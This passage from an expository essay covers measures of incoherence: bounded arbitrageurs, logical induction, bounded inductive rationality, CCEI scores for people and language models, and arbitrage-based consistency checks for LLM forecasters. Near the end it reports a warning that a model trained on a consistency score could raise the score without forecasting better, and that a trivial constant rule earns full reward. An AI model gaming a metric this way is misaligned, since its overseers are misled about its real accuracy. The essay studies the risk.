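If the measure depends on the opponent, one can specify the opponent as part of the measure. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, limits the arbitrageur to bets on at most k propositions linked by simple rules of inference. With k = 2, for instance, he can combine bets on a statement and its negation, and with k = 3, bets on two statements and their conjunction. Let Inc_k be the largest sure profit when the stakes add up to at most 1. An arbitrageur who can combine more bets can still make all the simpler trades, so

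Inc₂ ≤ Inc₃ ≤ … ≤ Inc,

where Inc is the profit with no limit on k. This is the neutral/sum rate, and so also the largest-difference distance to the nearest coherent credences.

For example, suppose an arbitrageur knows that at most one digit can be right and sells agent B bets on k of them. He collects 0.3k and pays out at most 1, so he needs at least four bets to guarantee a profit. His rate against B is 0.05 with four bets, 0.1 with five and 0.2 with all ten. Against agent A, his rate is zero for every k.

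For any fixed k, the time to compute the measure grows only as a power of the number of propositions, because the arbitrageur can check each small group separately. But the power rises with k. A thousand propositions form about 500,000 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. With no limit on group size, the arbitrageur must solve PSAT again.

Dragonevskiy tested language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, treating the probability a model gives to an affirmative answer as its credence. Bets on a statement and its negation, or on the same question in two formats, yielded sure profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Limited computing power is a poor excuse for these contradictions, because each involves only two propositions or two wordings of one proposition.

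He attributes some of them to the model learning to imitate authors who disagree. Suppose one author asserts a statement and writes 60 per cent of the time in one style and 40 per cent in another, while a second author denies the statement and uses the two styles in the opposite proportions. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the statement a probability of 0.6 in the first style and 0.4 in the second. An arbitrageur who buys a bet at 0.4 and sells the same bet at 0.6 gains 0.2. The style is evidence about who wrote a text, so the model has not made a mistake in prediction, and more computing power would not remove the discrepancy. But the style in which a user phrases a question is not evidence about the answer.

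The tester can also avoid the hard problem by choosing the questions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes tests that use events whose logical relations are known in advance, so a linear program can find the worst Dutch book from a model's answers alone. The score covers only contradictions that the chosen questions can reveal.

### Logical induction

An opponent with limited computing power might also learn from experience, which limits on the number of bets don't capture. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) allows him any strategy that he can compute quickly. The paper treats each mathematical sentence as a share worth 1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. On each day n, the agent posts a price for every sentence, and a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proven theorems. A trader is a rule for deciding what to buy and sell each day,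 and it must run in time that grows no faster than some power of n.

Mathematicians may never settle some of the sentences, so the theory values a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that agrees with the theorems proven so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let V(n, w) be the trader's net gain by day n if assignment w is correct. The trader exploits the agent if V never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the agent.

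For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most 10. From then on, each share it buys for 0.5 is worth 1, so its profit grows without limit. A trader can also profit from two sentences φ and ψ that nobody ever settles, if "φ or ψ" is a theorem. Ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3 cost 5 in total and are worth at least 10.

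Traders' trades must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise no agent could meet the criterion. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 0.5. A trader could profit by buying it at any price below 0.5 and by selling it at 0.5 or above. A trader that has to switch gradually from buying to selling must neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the agent can post that price. With this restriction, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any process of deduction, some computable agent meets the criterion.

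Such an agent's prices also provably converge to fully coherent limits. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The agent also learns patterns before anyone has proved the individual cases. Suppose a quick program produces an endless list of theorems, one a day, whose proofs take far longer to find. The agent's price for each theorem on the day it appears approaches 1 as the days pass, because a trader could otherwise keep buying the theorems cheaply and waiting for their proofs.

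The criterion treats agents A and B as we would want. If B keeps pricing each of the ten candidates at 0.3 for ever more remote digits, a trader can sell it all ten bets on each digit and gain 2 every time, once it is proved that the digit has only one value. If no efficient method can predict the digits better than chance, an agent that meets the criterion will price each candidate at about 0.1 in the long run, as A does. An opponent with unlimited computing power could still take 0.9 from A on every digit, but the criterion doesn't count that loss against A.

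### What the criterion leaves open at any given time

The guarantee applies only in the long run. Changing the agent's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion, so it could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for the first million days and still pass. Garrabrant and colleagues say their bounds on how fast an agent improves are poor, and call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

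The guarantee would be hard to extend to a single bet. The digit of π is difficult to compute, but ten very short programs can each print a different digit, and one of them will be right. A trader that happens to contain the right digit needs almost no computing power to beat A, so a limit on computing time can't exclude it, although it can exclude a trader that predicts endlessly many digits. On a single bet, one has to restrict what the opponent knows, as in the table for A and B, or which rules it can use, as Dragonevskiy does.

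Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) accept in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that no theory can specify the odds at which to bet on an unproven conjecture, or the best way to use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. Under their theory, an agent may start with bad bets on the digits of π, as long as it learns to make good ones.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Their theory concerns choices instead of prices. In each round the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward. The theory sets two conditions:

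1. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1, or a sure payment that alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The agent always receives this amount when it follows the recommendation, so its estimates must eventually be at least as high. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, it will receive about 0.5 on average when it tests this hypothesis, so its estimates must eventually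 be at least 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5. By the first condition, the agent must actually earn what it estimates, which is 0.5 in half the rounds and 0.6 in the other half, or 0.55 on average. To earn that, it must almost always take the digit when the sure payment is 0.3 and the sure payment when it is 0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of the first step. If the agent can efficiently identify an option in each round that guarantees a certain reward, its long-run average reward is at least the average guarantee. They interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. An agent that can always choose an option that pays a known amount may lose to an arbitrageur for a while, but in the long run it receives at least that amount on average.

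Oesterheld and colleagues also show that the agent needs more computing power than its hypotheses. If a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in advance, it could always recommend a different option and promise a higher reward. The agent would never test it, because testing means making the recommended choice. But the researchers construct an agent whose computing time exceeds that of the hypotheses only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. In each round, this agent holds an auction in which hypotheses bid the reward they promise, and those that promise more than they deliver run out of money.

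### A degree of incoherence or a pass mark

Neither theory measures how incoherent an agent is. An agent that loses 0.01 a day forever fails the logical induction criterion, as does one that loses 0.5 a day, but an agent that loses a million and then stops can pass. Both theories let one vary the difficulty of the test, however. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter time limit on traders would yield "dumber" agents that run faster, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states that the usual limit is not crucial to the definition. One could therefore rank agents by the most powerful class of traders that can't exploit them. But this ranking ignores the size of the losses, and an agent's behaviour over any finite period can't establish its rank.

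One could use the second theory to measure how incoherent an agent is by how far its average reward falls below the required level. In the example with π, an agent that always takes the sure payment earns 0.45, which is 0.1 below that level. Oesterheld and colleagues don't propose this measure, and it would give a perfect score even to an agent that took a billion rounds to learn.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a measure of incoherence for agents that revise their credences. Let D be the distance between an agent's current probabilities and the average of its probabilities after updating. The largest share of the agent's wealth that an arbitrageur can be sure of taking is D/(1 + D). If an agent now has a credence of 0.6 in rain, but its planned revisions average 0.5, D is 0.1 and the share is about 9 per cent. This measure limits how much the agent can stake but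 not what the arbitrageur can compute.

Dragonevskiy's proposal comes closest of these to measuring how incoherent an agent with limited computing power is, because it gives the size of the loss at a particular time against a specified class of opponents. The choice of class should depend on the purpose. To predict what an agent will lose, the class should include the opponents it is likely to meet, who may know far more than it does. To judge the agent's reasoning, one should exclude losses it could have avoided only through calculations beyond its computing power. By that standard, A's credences are faultless, but B's are not because B could have avoided its loss by adding up ten numbers.

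## Whether better scores go with better results

Agent B, which gave each of ten digits a credence of 0.3, missed a contradiction that it could easily have found. If an incoherence score detects faults of this kind, agents with bad scores should tend to do worse elsewhere, since poor reasoning would affect their other decisions. Economists have studied whether more consistent people tend to be wealthier, and computer scientists have studied whether language models' forecasts tend to be more accurate when they are more coherent.

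### Consistency and household wealth

The main evidence on wealth comes from Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014). *Who Is (More) Rational?* gave 25 decisions each to 1,182 Dutch adults, whose just-noticeable differences Dziewulski later estimated. In each decision the subject divided points between a blue account and a red one. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. The possible divisions varied between decisions. For example, one decision might allow 100 points in red, 50 in blue, or a mixture in which each blue point replaced two red ones. At the end the computer picked one decision and paid the subject €0.25 a point.

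The subjects came from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. Their CCEI averaged 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated subjects who chose at random. According to the appendix to Choi and colleagues' paper, 23 per cent of the panel subjects never violated GARP, and 45 per cent scored above 0.95. In the earlier experiment by Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, although they made 50 decisions and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

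Scores were lower among women and among older, poorer and less educated subjects, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points. All the personal characteristics together accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in scores.

Choi and colleagues compared each household's wealth with the CCEI of the person who ran its finances. Their main regression covers 517 households and adjusts for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. A CCEI one standard deviation higher went with 18 per cent more wealth, and other versions of the regression gave 15 to 19 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 3 to 33 per cent.

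The estimate hardly changed when the researchers controlled for income from earlier years, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan. It fell somewhat when they controlled for scores on a three-question test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. Each extra correct answer on that test was associated with about 12 per cent more wealth.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that also matters outside the laboratory. This is plausible, but the data don't establish that the ability caused the wealth. The wealth figures are for 2008 and 2009, around the time of the experiment, so wealth may have come first. People with savings and investments get practice at dividing money between assets, which is the experimental task. A wealthy family might also provide an inheritance and an upbringing that makes such tasks easy. People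 with higher scores were more likely to own a home, which Dutch tax law strongly favoured, but this may reflect either good judgement or help from parents.

It is also unclear how general the ability is. Another experiment on risk had included 624 of the same subjects, and von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström used it to estimate how often each person chose at random. The correlation between the two measures of consistency was only 0.178, much lower than it should have been if both accurately measured one general ability.

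A reanalysis of the same choices, Seror's *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases* (2024), suggests a more specific cause of low scores, namely inattention or attraction to whatever stands out. Seror treats each choice as a distorted version of the one the person would have made without bias, and looks for the degree of either bias that makes the corrected choices as consistent as possible. These corrections removed more than 99 per cent of the violations. The biases seemed to affect women, older subjects and less educated subjects more.

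Seror chose the corrections to raise the score, so some of their success may come from the method's flexibility. He checked that random choosers would still violate GARP about as often on the corrected budgets, which shows that the corrected test is still demanding. But the check doesn't show how many of a random chooser's violations the same fitting would remove. If his account is right, a low score in this experiment may reflect how people perceive a graph of two accounts more than how they manage money.

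The link with wealth also doesn't favor extractable loss over other measures of incoherence. Choi and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they repeated their analysis with Varian's index and with the Houtman-Maks index, which counts the choices that must be discarded to make the rest consistent rather than measuring a loss in money.

### A perfect score for a bad rule

Suppose a subject puts every point in the blue account, whatever the budget. These choices maximize a utility function that counts only blue points, so they satisfy GARP and score 1. But when the budget allows 100 points in red or 50 in blue, the subject gets an equal chance of 50 points or nothing, when they could have had an equal chance of 100 or nothing. Nobody who wants money should prefer the first gamble, whatever their attitude to risk. Choi and colleagues found 29 subjects who almost always chose the same end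 of the budget line.

They devised a stricter test that exposes this rule. The two accounts are equally likely to pay, so the colours shouldn't matter. The test therefore adds a mirror image of each decision, with the colours swapped. In the example, the subject bought 50 blue points when 50 red would have cost half as much. In the mirror image, the subject bought 50 red points when 50 blue would have cost half as much. These two purchases contradict each other, so the CCEI falls from 1 to 0.5.

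The average across all subjects fell from 0.881 on the ordinary score to 0.733 on the stricter one, which detects a mistake that the ordinary score misses. When Choi and colleagues added the stricter score to their regression, they found no sign that it had a separate link with wealth, although the estimate was imprecise.

### Language models with budgets

A simple rule can also explain a high score when the agent is a language model. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 budget decisions about risk, spending over time, sharing with others, and food. *Revealed Rationality* reports that GPT-3.5's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, which is higher than people score in comparable experiments. A model that always bought equal amounts of both goods, or always spent half its budget on each, would score 1.

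Such a rule may be a sensible way to handle some of these decisions. The score alone doesn't show whether a model weighs the options or applies the same formula to everything. *Revealed Rationality* also notes that the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and suggests that richer tests would be more informative. These would be easy to run, because a language model can answer far more questions than a human subject.

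Later tests covered more models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in 100 simulations per area, versions of GPT and DeepSeek were more consistent than versions of Qwen and Llama. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), also by Seror, adapts the CCEI to moral questions. Models answer the same survey several times with different sets of permitted answers, and each answer they choose counts as preferred to the other permitted answers.

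The results depend on how researchers prompt the model. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such findings vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter. It also questions whether revealed preference theory applies to these models, since the theory assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets. If changing a model's role changes its preferences, a CCEI measured in one role may not predict its choices well in another.

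None of these scores shows whether a model chooses well. Moral questions may have no agreed standard for comparison. Forecasts are easier to check, because events eventually show which ones were accurate.

### Turning contradictory forecasts into a profit

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores a model by the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee from its forecasts. It treats each forecast as the opening price in a market where his trades move the price. If he moves a price from p₀ to p, he earns ln p − ln p₀ dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it doesn't. Each purchase raises the price of the next, which limits his profit, so the score doesn't need to be divided by the size of his bets.

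Suppose a model forecasts 0.7 for an event, but 0.4 when the question has different wording.

1. The arbitrageur moves both prices to the same value p.
2. If the event happens, he earns log(p/0.7) + log(p/0.4).
3. If it doesn't, he earns log((1 − p)/0.3) + log((1 − p)/0.6).
4. His guaranteed profit is the smaller of these amounts, which is greatest when they are equal. This happens at p = 0.555, where he earns 0.095 either way.

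The same calculation works for a question and its negation if we first subtract the negation's forecast from 1. The agent with a credence of 0.6 in both an event and its complement loses 0.041. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as inconsistent if the profit is at least 0.01, roughly the profit from forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6.

The measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1 than the neutral rates do. Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation add up to 0.9, and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1. Both totals differ from 1 by 0.1, and both pairs have a neutral/sum rate of 0.05. But the arbitrageur earns 0.057 from the first pair and only 0.010 from the second. This seems reasonable, because the first pair implies that the negation has a probability of both 11 per cent and 1 per cent.

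The arbitrageur's profit is also the largest improvement in total logarithmic score that the model could guarantee by changing its forecasts. It therefore plays the same role for the logarithmic rule as the squared distance does in de Finetti's argument about penalties. This gives some reason to expect more coherent forecasts to be more accurate, but the guaranteed improvement may be a small part of the total error. If the event in the example happens, the two forecasts have a total penalty of 1.27, and removing the contradiction reduces it by only 0.095.

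### Whether more coherent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested 15 forecasters built from 2024 models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, some of them told to reason first. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and concerned events after the models' training data ended. The researchers applied ten consistency checks. One requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of P and Q.

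Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts. The table shows how closely different measures of inconsistency correlated with this score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Measure | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Profit, negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
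| Profit, "or" check | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Profit, all ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Standard deviations from consistency, all ten checks | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But exam results, which involve no consistency checks, predicted accuracy nearly as well as the arbitrageur's profit did. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more coherent and more accurate, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for later models. With at most 15 forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 0.8.

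The negation check is the closest to a textbook Dutch book, but on the news questions the forecasters that did worse on it were, if anything, more accurate. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, was still inconsistent on 58 per cent of the negation pairs from the websites.

The fifth row of the table matters most for the choice of yardstick. This measure doesn't use the arbitrageur's profit. It assumes that a coherent forecaster estimates each probability from a limited random sample, and calculates how many standard deviations separate the actual forecasts from consistency. For forecasts q and r of an event and its negation, it is approximately

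|q + r − 1| / √(q(1 − q) + r(1 − r)).

Overall, the other measure of incoherence tracked accuracy better than extractable profit did on both sets of questions. One possible reason is that the profit can become very large when forecasts are close to 0 or 1, so a few extreme answers may dominate the average. Evidence that coherence goes with accuracy therefore does not show that extractable profit is the best measure of coherence.

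A forecaster can also do well on these checks without knowing anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50 per cent to every question passes the negation check and the check on different wordings. It passes seven of the ten checks in all. On the other three, the arbitrageur's profit is 0.069, 0.170 and 0.185, which gives an average over all ten of about 0.042. By this measure, the forecaster is more coherent than o1-mini, whose average was 0.06. A forecaster that treated every basic event as an independent coin toss and worked out the combinations correctly would pass all ten.

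### Making a forecaster more coherent

A correlation between coherence and accuracy across forecasters doesn't show that making one of them more coherent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program, ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it writes a related question, gets the model's forecasts for both, and replaces the original forecast with the price the arbitrageur would have set. It can then repeat this on the revised forecasts.

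The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on news questions after four rounds. The last check requires the forecast for P to equal the average of the forecasts for P given Q and given not-Q, weighted by the probabilities of Q and not-Q. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Check used for revision | Average profit on that check | Average profit on all ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.030 → 0.046 | 0.185 → 0.201 |
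| Different wordings | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.030 → 0.026 | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Weighted average | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.030 → 0.017 | 0.185 → 0.173 |

Using the negation check to revise forecasts eliminated most of the contradictions it targeted, but it increased contradictions elsewhere and made the forecasts less accurate. Using the negation and wording checks together also worsened the Brier score, to 0.202. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy and warn that a model trained on a consistency score could learn to raise the score without forecasting better.

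A revision that is sure to improve the total score can still make the original answers worse, because the guarantee covers the question and its negation together. The Brier score in the table covers only the original questions. Suppose a model correctly gives an event a probability of 0.9 but misreads the negated question and answers 0.6. The revision moves the forecast for the event to the arbitrageur's price, 0.71. If the event happens, the forecast for the negation improves a great deal, but the squared error of the original forecast rises from 0.01 to 0.08 because the mistaken answer pulled it down.

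More encouragingly, the two revisions that reduced contradictions overall also improved accuracy, but coherence may not be the reason. Revising a forecast in light of another wording amounts to averaging two answers, which usually reduces random error. A fairer test would compare this method with averaging several answers to the same wording.

Training on coherent data can improve predictions of something that is itself fairly coherent. In *GARP-EFM* (2026), Aguiar and Kashaev further trained a general forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP. According to *Revealed Rationality*, this substantially improved its predictions of what consumers would buy. The training taught the model a pattern that real shoppers roughly follow. This result doesn't show that rewarding a model for consistency would improve its own choices, because a model that always chose the blue account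 would earn the full reward.
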